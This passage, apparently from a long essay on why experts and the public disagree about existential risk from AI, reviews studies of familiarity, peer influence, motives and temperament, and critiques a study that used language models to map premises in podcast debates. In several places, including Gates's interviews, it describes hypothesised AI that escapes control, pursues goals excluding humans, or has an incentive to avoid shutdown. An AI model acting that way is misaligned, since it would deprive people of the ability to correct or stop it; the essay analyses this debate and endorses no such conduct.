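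Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher burden of proof for what they call extraordinary interventions. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 gives three marks of such a measure: it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger they think its justification must be. They worry that such measures tend to grow. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach might begin by restricting chip exports and end up licensing every model and limiting what researchers can publish. They also note that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

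Kapoor and Narayanan instead recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example through better security for hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures are useful whether or not AI is the source of the threat, so skeptics and concerned people can both support them. They are most effective against people who misuse AI, so anyone who thinks a superhuman AI would be the attacker will consider them worthwhile but far from sufficient, and will still want some of the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan call extraordinary.

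This disagreement reflects another about what counts as leaving things alone. Kapoor and Narayanan treat restricting AI as the act that needs justifying. Bensinger thinks the risky act is building AI smarter than people, and that "maybe we won't all die" is a much weaker assurance than people normally require before doing anything. The joint statement puts part of the burden on developers, who should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe, but it does not specify who must find those reports convincing before a company can release a model.

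## Familiarity, trust, motives and values

A safety report may satisfy one reader and not another for reasons that have little to do with its contents. One reader may know the subject better, trust the writer more, have more to lose by agreeing, or be more anxious. Such explanations could be true regardless of what the arguments for AI risk are, and people on each side readily use them to explain the other side's views.

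### Whether skeptics have read less

If skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, people who know the safety literature should worry more than people who don't, and the evidence mostly supports this. Skeptics who study the literature should also change their minds, but the evidence mostly suggests they don't.

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, familiarity was weakly associated with concern. The largest difference involved scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew this topic well or fairly well, 15% (about 4 of 26) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% (about 35 of 85) of the rest. The 26 probably included the seven or so safety researchers in the sample, whose average on this statement was so low that none of them can have agreed with it. Without them, the figure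 would be 4 of 19, or 21%. Part of the difference therefore reflects only safety researchers' knowledge of their own field's vocabulary.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Yet the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate barely changed.

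Both findings make sense if concern leads people to read the safety literature. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are already concerned about AI risk. Half of those 200 read the literature, as do a tenth of the other 800, and the reading changes nobody's mind. Then 100 of the 180 readers are concerned (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-readers (12%). A survey would find a strong link between familiarity and concern even though reading had no effect. A prior intuition could also cause both familiarity and concern, since someone who already thinks of AI as an agent will probably find the literature more interesting and the danger more real.

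The 2023 skeptics were also unusual. The organisers chose people who had put the risk below 1% in a tournament where participants exchanged arguments for months, which excluded anyone those arguments had already persuaded. This selection could make the arguments look less persuasive than they are. A first encounter with the AI risk argument might change many minds even if another 80 hours changes the minds of very few of the remaining skeptics.

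What people are familiar with also matters. PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* describes a study of British and Arab participants in which competence with AI predicted favourable views of it about as strongly as personality did. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more often were less likely to think that AI systems with feelings would be especially dangerous to humanity. Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. There is therefore data to support both the complaint that skeptics don't know the safety literature and the complaint that concerned people don't know the technology.

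Randomly assigning people to read would separate the effect of reading from the choice to read, but the experiments so far have been brief. Field's respondents read for less than five minutes, with no significant effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control of AI, the question closest to the AI risk argument, was inconclusive. One sitting can evidently change some opinions about AI, but nobody has yet randomly assigned half of a group of experts to several weeks of reading and compared them with the other half.

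### Learning from peers and conforming to them

If trust explains the disagreement, people should change their minds when those they trust do, but not when other people do. The 2023 participants expected to behave roughly this way, since each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

A person might follow their peers because they treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which psychologists call informational influence, or because they want to conform to the group, which is normative influence. Rosenberg and colleagues think informational influence is more likely here but leave separating the two to future work.

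Learning from peers and conforming to them should have different effects. Someone who is learning from a peer will take a private remark as seriously as a public one. They will also want to know why the peer's opinion changed, and will give the change less weight if the peer merely adopted a new employer's view. Someone who is conforming will respond mainly to what the group says openly, and may give a different estimate of the risk when nobody can trace it to them. Researchers could test this by asking some members of a group for signed estimates and others for anonymous ones.

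Learning from peers can also mislead people who count the same evidence several times. Suppose you put the risk at 1% and think a certain expert is three times as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't. One such expert's warning should raise your estimate to about 3%. Warnings from three such experts who reached their views independently should raise it to about 21%, but if two of them adopted the first one's view, it should stay at about 3%. Alignment researchers often read the same essays, and superforecasters often learn the same methods, so agreement within either group is weaker evidence than the number of people who agree suggests. Blake, one of the 2023 skeptics, complained that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

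Hostility doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. After the project, seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants said the same about the skeptics. Only four people in all were dissatisfied. People can find someone courteous and well informed without treating that person's judgment as evidence.

Distrust can also reinforce itself. If you judge a forecaster partly by whether their opinion about AI seems sensible, every disagreement lowers your trust in them, so you give their next opinion less weight. Two reasonable people can come to disagree more in this way, even if neither ignores an argument.

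### Careers, money and group loyalty

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true or wants to be seen to believe it. People on both sides have such motives. A safety researcher's salary, grants and friendships may depend on the danger being real, and an AI company may benefit if its products seem powerful enough to be dangerous. An engineer who enjoys building models has a reason to believe they are safe. An academic who studies present harms may think that concern about extinction competes with their own work for attention and funding.

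If self-interest drove opinions about AI risk, people in industry should be more inclined to dismiss the risk and to see safety work as an obstacle. Among Field's respondents, people in industry were indeed much more likely than safety researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated. But they also disagreed most strongly that safety work slows important progress and wastes time, which is the opposite of what self-interest would predict. They averaged 1.86 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 2.14 for the safety researchers and 2.29 for the academics. Only about 14 of the respondents worked in industry, so this is weak evidence.

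The views of company heads are even harder to explain by self-interest. Huang, whose company sells the chips, dismisses the danger, while Amodei, whose company trains the models, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome as high as 25%. A critic can say that Huang is protecting his sales and that Amodei is advertising the power of his product. Because self-interest can explain a high estimate as easily as a low one, it doesn't predict which one a company head will give.

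Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. This accusation is partly about motives, but researchers can test whether the distraction occurs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, according to Neuroscience News. The University of Zurich reports that people stayed alert to present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This counts against the idea that the warnings distract people, but it isn't evidence about why anyone issues them.

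People also accuse the other side of being unusually closed to evidence. The best test of this accusation concerns American politics rather than AI. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers with opposing theories to design two studies with 6,181 participants. They gave participants evidence for political statements and measured how far each person moved towards it. Conservatives moved less than liberals, but only by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. If you picked one conservative and one liberal at random, the conservative would be more rigid about 51 times in 100. People with more extreme views were also slightly more rigid, with coefficients averaging about 0.07 in the second study. If the same is true of AI, you can infer very little about how someone handles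 evidence from the fact that their estimate of the risk is extreme.

#### Who enters the field

Professions can differ in their views of AI risk even if nobody's job affects their opinions. People who find the risk argument convincing are more likely to become safety researchers, and those who stop believing it have a reason to leave. Selection also affects who develops AI, because someone who expects it to kill everyone may refuse to build it, or resign as Coxon did. Audiences select themselves too. The median listener at the Harvard talk already put the risk at 40–60% before it began.

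Selection makes a consensus among specialists weaker evidence than it appears, but not worthless. People rarely become homeopaths if they think homeopathy is useless, or seismologists if they think earthquakes are harmless, so both professions agree that their subject is important, even though only the seismologists are right.

Researchers could study how much of the consensus comes from selection by asking people for their estimates of the risk when they enter the field and again a few years later. If newcomers are already as worried as their senior colleagues, selection explains most of the difference from other professions. If they become more worried after joining, the cause could be better evidence or pressure to conform, and comparing signed and anonymous estimates would help distinguish the two.

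#### What a debunking argument can establish

A debunking argument explains why people hold a belief without depending on whether the belief is true. An essay from the Social Science Research Council observes that popular stories about AI often describe a period of upheaval followed by a new Eden, as many Judeo-Christian stories do. A skeptic might conclude from this that fear of AI is a new form of religion.

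Concerned people can do the same. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, a study of 543 people from several countries, describes pessimism aversion as a tendency to be overly optimistic about AI by neglecting its dangers. People who felt in control of their own lives had more positive attitudes to AI, and this tendency statistically accounted for part of the link. A concerned reader might conclude from this that skepticism about AI risk is wishful thinking.

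A person's motives are grounds for discounting their view of AI risk only if they would have held that view whether or not it was true, which is hard to show about anyone who also gives reasons. Even then, a reader who is certain that a safety researcher would report a high risk in any case should return to the estimate they had before hearing the report, but has no reason to go lower. Likewise, a reader who discounts a skeptic whose salary depends on AI has no reason to raise their estimate above what it was before hearing the skeptic. Someone who discounts both still has to assess the arguments and the incidents themselves.

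### Temperament, politics and worldview

Psychologists have looked for traits that predict concern about AI, but most of their studies measure general unease about AI rather than belief in an existential catastrophe, and a person can have one without the other. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their greatest worry. This is compatible with the 10% median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. The phrase "existential threat" can also mislead. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, uses it for anything that calls people's well-being or existence into question, which could include losing a job.

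There are conflicting findings about politics. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) summarises earlier surveys in which conservatives, older people and people with less formal education were more apprehensive about AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a similar pattern. But when Clearer Thinking tested 12 traits together as predictors of average concern across 16 possible problems with AI, none of its three measures of conservatism made a significant difference, and neither did religiosity or knowledge of AI. The only significant predictors were being a woman (with a coefficient of 0.25) and spirituality.

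People who are uneasy about AI don't necessarily support regulating it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that right-leaning members of the public were less likely to want governments to act now to regulate AI systems with feelings. A conservative may be more nervous about AI than a progressive and more suspicious of the government that would control it.

The results for personality are clearer, but they also concern general attitudes to AI. The study that PsyPost describes found that people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, saw AI as less beneficial and more concerning in both the British and the Arab groups. An anxious person may dread surveillance or unemployment without believing that AI will take over. Risk aversion should affect what people want done more than what they expect to happen, because a cautious person and a daring one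 can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% but disagree about whether to accept it.

Beliefs about the end of the world are more closely related to the AI risk argument. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* describes a survey of 1,409 American adults, about a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant considered one of five kinds of global risk, so only about 280 were asked about technological dangers such as unregulated AI. Across the five kinds, people rated the risk as more severe if they thought the end was near or that humans would cause it. Those who expected God or another supernatural force to cause it were less willing to support extreme preventive action. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that these patterns held after the researchers controlled for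 neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking.

The survey is some evidence that worldview affects how people respond to catastrophic risks. But the link is partly circular, because anyone who expects humanity to destroy itself soon already has a reason to rate the risk from a dangerous technology as severe. The survey also can't show which belief came first, since reading about AI might have led someone to expect the end to be near.

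### Seeing a mind in the machine

Some people attribute thoughts and intentions to machines more readily than others, and this could make AI seem more like a rival to them. If so, describing an AI as though it had a mind should make people more afraid of it.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested this in four experiments with 2,702 participants. In the last two, people read about an AI called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion drops its goal of doing calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure when a cool breeze enters the room. Other participants read about an AI with both capacities or neither.

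The descriptions strongly affected what people thought of Corion. Whether the text described it as autonomous accounted for 73% of the variation in perceived autonomy in the third experiment and 62% in the fourth, excluding variation explained by the other description. But it accounted for only about 1% and 0.3% of the variation in how harmful people thought AI was, and had no detectable effect on their support for restrictions. Describing the AI as sentient increased perceived harm in only one of the three experiments that tested this. Autonomy seems to increase perceived harm a little more reliably than sentience does, which fits the AI risk argument's emphasis on goals, but both effects are tiny.

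Wording alone seems to matter even less. Besides the group that read warnings, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people articles about language models or recommendation systems in two versions. One version used human-like wording, saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. For both technologies together, the results favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording did not affect people's fear of losing control of AI, but for language models alone they were inconclusive.

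These experiments varied what people read about a machine for a few minutes, so they can't rule out a larger effect from a lifelong tendency to see minds in things or from years of conversation with chatbots. The influence may also run the other way, with fear of AI leading people to see a mind in it. Hou and colleagues found weak evidence that people who had read the warnings about AI later described a chatbot in more human-like terms.

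### Values

People who agree about the facts could still disagree because of their values. In the survey of end-of-world beliefs, people who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action against it, which the researchers found puzzling. Few people on either side of the AI debate welcome human extinction, but the two sides might still differ in how much they care about a small chance of it.

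The 2023 skeptics don't seem to have cared less about catastrophe than the concerned group did. One skeptic, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Both took small probabilities seriously, and they disagreed with the concerned group mainly about how likely the catastrophe is.

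## Tracing disagreements to premises in public debate

The 2023 skeptics had two months to explain what they expected and what they cared about. People who argue about AI in public rarely separate the two, but researchers can analyze their recorded arguments to see where they diverge. In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong did this with hundreds of podcast interviews. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk from AI differed mostly over causes and forecasts, and less over facts or values.

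### Five kinds of premise

Most opinions rest on several claims of different kinds. The researchers distinguish five. (These are types of claim, and any of the five premises of the AI risk argument could depend on several of them.)

| Type | Form | Example from the AI debate | What might settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | X is or was the case | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | Checking the record |
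| Forecast | X will happen | Superintelligent AI will arrive gradually | Waiting, and scoring predictions |
| Causal | X leads to Y | Having many AI developers makes a rogue AI easier to stop | Research and experiments |
| Definitional | X counts as Y | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | Agreeing on what the words mean |
| Evaluative | X is good or bad | It is wrong to experiment on eight billion people without their consent | Negotiation, or an appeal to a value both sides share |

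A remedy for one kind of disagreement can be useless for another. *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) gives the example of two managers who disagree about opening a daycare centre at work. If one doubts that it would help parents, they can look at companies that already have a centre. But if both expect it to help parents, and one thinks it unfair to employees without children, that evidence won't bring them closer to agreement.

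People seem to distinguish moral disagreements from causal ones. When Koçak and colleagues asked 463 participants how managers who disagreed might reach agreement, participants mentioned research and statistics only when the managers disagreed purely about causes. In a later experiment, 475 participants expected a moral disagreement to be harder to settle than a causal one. This result is shaky, because participants in the earlier experiment had thought agreement was harder to reach when the managers disagreed about causes. Both experiments measured what onlookers expected, not whether anyone settled a dispute.

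### How the podcast study worked

The material came from episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's podcast, apart from two that the researchers couldn't obtain. These are long interviews, often two or three hours, which appeared between April 2018 and March 2026. Many of the guests are AI researchers or technology executives. The researchers used three language models throughout. Models from Anthropic and DeepSeek did each task separately, and then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The procedure had six steps:

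1. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. From each summary, they extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unstated. A typical argument had five premises.
3. They sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, left out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, and had 9,182 pairs.
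4. For each pair, the models asked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement.
5. In the remaining pairs, they looked for divergences, which are places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing, and labelled each with one of the five types.
6. They separated root divergences from derivative ones. A root divergence is a disagreement over a premise that would remain even if the two people settled their other disagreements. A derivative one would disappear once they settled a root.

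For example, two people may disagree about whether governments should license AI models only because they disagree about whether AI will seek power.

The labels apply to conclusions, not people. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that present risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from overly capable AI. The models labelled this conclusion optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

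### Where the arguments diverged

On existential risk, 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) conflicted. The models found 19,499 divergences in these pairs and classified 12,761 of them as roots, an average of about 1.7 roots per pair in which they found any.

The table gives each type's share of the root divergences. The figure in brackets is the share we would expect if disagreement were equally likely to fall on any premise. For instance, if 30% of the premises in two arguments are causal, about 30% of their root divergences would be causal.

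| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causes and forecasts make up two-thirds of the roots in the debate about existential risk. The 9,182 pairs all come from the same 193 conclusions, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly resampled the conclusions. They found an excess of 6 to 17 percentage points for causal roots and 11 to 19 for forecasts, so neither excess is likely to be due to which conclusions the guests happened to express. The 2023 adversarial collaboration also found that the two sides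 differed more in their expectations than in their values.

The result for values is less secure. Among all the divergences about existential risk, root or derivative, 16.1% were evaluative, almost exactly the expected share. The share drops to 11.1% among the roots alone, because the models judged that many of the disagreements about values followed from other disagreements. This is plausible, since someone who thinks a catastrophe impossible will naturally also think it wrong to delay useful technology. But deciding which disagreements are roots was the hardest judgment in the procedure, and the two first-round models both matched the final classification in only 72.5% of cases.

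The debate about jobs depends even more on forecasts. In one pair, the economist Paul Krugman denies that robots will take all our jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expects displacement to be modest for five years and then increase rapidly. What happens to employment will settle much of this disagreement. Only 37% of the pairs about jobs conflicted, partly because an optimist and a pessimist can both expect AI to eliminate many jobs.

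On AI companionship, just 26% of the pairs conflicted. A guest who thinks that chatbots comfort lonely people can also think that companies will use chatbots to manipulate people. Values and definitions accounted for a larger share of the conflicts than in the other two debates. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such measurements, but he thought human company was worth more. This topic had only 65 conclusions, so the larger share could easily be due to chance.

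### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One of the study's worked examples compares LeCun with Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are near opposite ends of the range. LeCun concludes that people are overstating the catastrophic risks, which gradual development and countermeasures can manage. Yampolskiy concludes that permanent control of superintelligent AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven divergences between the two arguments and classified three as roots:

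- **Forecast:** Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Causal:** Can well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones and so make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **Factual:** People have found countermeasures to past technologies. Does that pattern apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

According to the models, the other four divergences follow from the forecast. They concern whether developers can add safeguards step by step, whether they can make AI reliably obedient, whether better AI is also safer AI, and whether the right comparison is a perpetual motion machine or LeCun's example, the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades.

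The interviews cast doubt on this analysis. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that people can "keep up for a while" with improving systems, but not indefinitely. He describes one sudden jump, in which a model becomes superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run and is already dangerous when testing begins. If LeCun persuaded him that no such jump would happen, he would drop that scenario but still expect every safeguard to fail eventually. Agreeing on the forecast would therefore not settle the four disagreements that supposedly follow from it.

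LeCun's interview suggests a better candidate for the root of the disagreement. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says there will be no mathematical proof that AI is safe, and that designers will sometimes get the safeguards wrong and have to correct them. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting them slightly wrong would kill everyone. He and Yampolskiy therefore agree that nobody can guarantee safety, but disagree about whether people would survive the mistakes and learn from them. The causal and factual roots are both versions of this question. In each, the models paired a claim of LeCun's with Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance. Yet the models left LeCun's most direct answer to that premise out of the 15 premises they extracted from his argument.

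The seemingly factual root of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement is a choice of reference class. They could agree about the history of every past technology and still disagree about whether AI should be grouped with those technologies.

These corrections don't overturn the study's general result, because whether people could recover from a failure is also a question about causes and the future. But they change the advice someone would take from the example. Evidence about how well people recover when an AI system escapes control might narrow the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy more than evidence that AI is improving gradually, which should have little effect on it.

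The researchers add that the two men don't disagree over values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. That is surely right, but neither of the extracted arguments contains an evaluative premise, so the models had no values to compare. Elsewhere in the interview, Yampolskiy does object on moral grounds that developers would be experimenting on eight billion people, who can't give informed consent because they can't understand what they would be agreeing to.

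### Design against emergence

The researchers also had the models group arguments that rely on the same causal story. For existential risk, this produced 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones, which the researchers sorted by hand under five questions. They summarise the whole dispute as one between design, the view that AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, and emergence, the view that it is a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee.

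In the most common pessimistic story, which appears in 14 arguments from 12 guests, a superintelligent AI pursues goals that have no place for humans. In one of the optimistic stories, which appears in six arguments from five guests, AI lacks any drive to dominate because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

Fridman put the design view to Yampolskiy by reading out a post in which LeCun said that AI doesn't just happen, because people build it and decide what it becomes. Yampolskiy answered that this was true of older software, whose rules programmers wrote themselves. Today, he said, developers supply data and computing power, and the model grows like an "alien plant" whose abilities take years to discover. The exchange illustrates the contrast better than anything in the two arguments that the models compared, but it doesn't appear in them. (The models extracted several arguments from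 some interviews, so it may appear in another.)

The contrast also makes LeCun and Yampolskiy seem further apart than they are. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that critics who call large language models uncontrollable are right. He puts his hopes in a different kind of system that would choose its answers by optimising an objective that includes safeguards such as obeying people. The two may therefore largely agree about language models and disagree about what developers will build next. If developers keep making more capable language models instead of switching to LeCun's design, his argument is much less reassuring.

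The contrast between design and emergence fits some of the arguments well and others badly. The most common optimistic story, which covers ten arguments from ten guests, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. This claim is mostly about timing, and someone could believe it while thinking that AI's abilities emerge unpredictably. Only about three in ten of the arguments on each side concern whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it. Another of the five questions, whether precaution is premature or overdue, is partly about how much evidence people should demand.

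Before the revised analysis, the abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* already explained the debate about existential risk as a dispute about design and emergence, and the debate about jobs as evolution against revolution, which the revision calls continuity against rupture. The new analysis produced the same contrast between design and emergence, which is somewhat reassuring. But the people who sorted the new list of stories already knew the earlier conclusion, and someone who didn't might have summed up the list differently.

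### Weaknesses of the method

Fridman's guests are a narrow sample of people who argue about AI, and they mostly weren't arguing with each other. The paired interviews are up to eight years apart, so a forecast from 2018 may contradict one from 2026 because AI changed in between, even if the two guests would agree today.

Another problem is that the baseline assumes every premise is equally open to dispute, when people often cite facts because nobody disputes them. In the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, 12 of the 23 premises are factual (52%), seven are causal (30%), three are forecasts (13%) and one is definitional (4%). One of the three roots is factual, so facts come out well below their expected share. But one of the 12 facts is that perpetual motion machines are impossible, which LeCun is unlikely to dispute. Forecasts about AI are more likely to conflict, since both sides are predicting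 the same future. Facts fell far below the baseline in all three debates, as they would if the baseline were too high for facts. The researchers reply that comparisons between the debates don't depend on the baseline being right. This is a fair defence of the finding that forecasts matter more for jobs than for companionship, but a weaker defence of the claim that people seldom disagree about facts.

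#### Premises that nobody stated

Guests left 42.5% of the evaluative premises unstated, and the models filled them in on the assumption that each argument was coherent. The researchers see this as a safeguard, because otherwise the study would miss values that speakers take for granted. But it means that much of the evidence about values is the models' interpretation.

Other research suggests caution about such interpretations. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats filling in the missing part of an argument as interpretation. It also lists earlier collections of arguments with missing parts, some of which report agreement between readers only for a preliminary step. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found moderate agreement between models and people about what texts imply. People also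 often disagreed with each other, and on one set of texts their majority agreement fell to 65% when they reviewed corrected inferences.

Using several models helps less than it might, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten language models acting as judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If the two first-round models in the podcast study shared errors to the same degree, they would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, so it helps that the podcast study used models from three companies. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, so replacing all three with better ones might not solve the problem.

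#### The human check

Two doctoral students tested part of the procedure. They extracted arguments from 30 summaries, then read the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found any invented content. In an earlier round, with a previous version of the procedure, one or both had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. These results are good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a list of premises that a trained reader finds reasonable.

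But the students worked from summaries that the models had written, so their check couldn't reveal whether a summary had left out something important from the interview. They could also have accepted an unstated premise just because it was plausible, since they had no sentence to compare it with. The check didn't cover the later steps, in which the models decided which conclusions conflicted, where the arguments diverged and which divergences were roots. The percentages in the study's main results come from those steps, and the evidence for them is how often the models agreed. On existential risk, the two first-round models both found a given conflict 74% of the time and placed it at exactly the same point in the arguments 60% of the time.

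### Whether the method can detect an intuition

Intuitions don't come from stated reasons, so a method that collects stated reasons can detect them only indirectly. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs that motivate people may differ from the ones they use to justify themselves, and that people may not know what motivated them. The podcast study therefore examines where arguments diverge and doesn't try to settle why people came to believe them.

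It may even make intuitions look like reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. To complete his argument against existential risk, the models added the unstated premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, and labelled it factual. But whether such a claim is extraordinary depends on what a person assumes will happen by default. When the models compared Andreessen with Yudkowsky, they identified a disagreement about this premise, but labelled it a forecast and treated it as a consequence of another dispute, over whether the argument for AI risk is self-contradictory.

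The researchers recognise part of this problem. Their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. One dispute in the same comparison was over whether arguments for AI risk are testable, and the models classified it as a factual root. Another pair disagreed about whether probability estimates are valid, and the researchers reclassified that dispute as evaluative. Differences in tolerance for speculation are therefore spread across several types, so the totals can't show how common they are.

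Assuming that arguments are coherent also causes errors. If someone can't fault any step of the AI risk argument but still finds its conclusion unbelievable, the procedure would assign them a clear objection that they never held.

The method can still suggest where to look for intuitions. If many arguments on one side start from the same premise and none of them supports it, the premise may well express an intuition. Testing this would require asking the speakers to suppose the premise is false and seeing whether they change their conclusion. The models' separation of root from derivative divergences is only a guess at the result of that test.

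On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman came close to asking Yampolskiy such a question when he suggested that the dangers might be decades away rather than years. Yampolskiy replied that he "can go with that", and his conclusion didn't change, so it evidently doesn't depend on an early date. It may depend on his argument that no complex software stays free of bugs forever. Or he may be using that argument to try to explain an intuition that people can't keep control of something far more intelligent than they are. Fridman didn't ask what Yampolskiy would think if people could survive the bugs.

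## Interviews, surveys and experiments

An interviewer who plans the questions in advance can ask the follow-up that Fridman didn't. Interviews are good for discovering objections that nobody had thought to list. Researchers can then use surveys to estimate how many people hold each objection, and experiments to test whether changing a single detail changes anyone's answer.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

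In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the AI risk argument. All but five had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and 22% of the interviewees said that people would never build advanced AI. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, reported by Playtech, only 3.9% thought human-level AI impossible, and 22.3% thought it already existed. The samples and definitions differ, but the interviews are a poor guide to how common each opinion is now. They are still useful as a record of the kinds of objection researchers raised.

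Gates gave the interviewees two arguments that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous. The first was that they will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Interviewees were split on both. Some expected developers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of their work, or to catch problems in testing. Some said that alignment needn't be perfect, or that humans have alignment problems too and the world copes with them. Others expected developers to choose objectives that don't reward self-preservation. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

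Gates and a colleague suspected that many of these objections came from an intuition that the worst case is not very bad or not very likely. They also noticed that many researchers assumed somebody else was dealing with the problem. Both are good hypotheses, but an hour of conversation can't confirm them. The objections that Field later tested in a survey came from these interviews.

The questions caused some of the difficulty. Each argument combined a prediction with the judgment that the predicted outcome is dangerous, so someone who expected AI to depart from its designers' intentions in harmless ways had no simple way to answer. Asking people to react to an argument is also leading, because it tells them which danger the interviewer has in mind. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the interviews to therapy and suspects that the relationship between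 interviewer and interviewee affects how open they are, regardless of how good the arguments are.

People can also invent reasons on the spot. Thirty interviewees said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, yet nine of them later estimated when it might. For those nine, "never" was probably a first reaction, and they may have come up with any reasons for it afterwards.

Gates also asked 58 people whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had, the share among all 97 would be 25%. Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Few studies in this field follow up after so long. However,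 "a lasting effect" could mean a large or small change in either direction, and people were reporting it to the project that had interviewed them.

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, describes searching the interviews for signs, such as demographic differences, that might predict who will find the argument convincing. Gates calls the process messy and gave up on publishing its details.

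### What researchers thought the concerned had misunderstood

In its first survey of machine-learning researchers, AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Most of the 118 who answered thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings, and 74 described the mistakes they had in mind.

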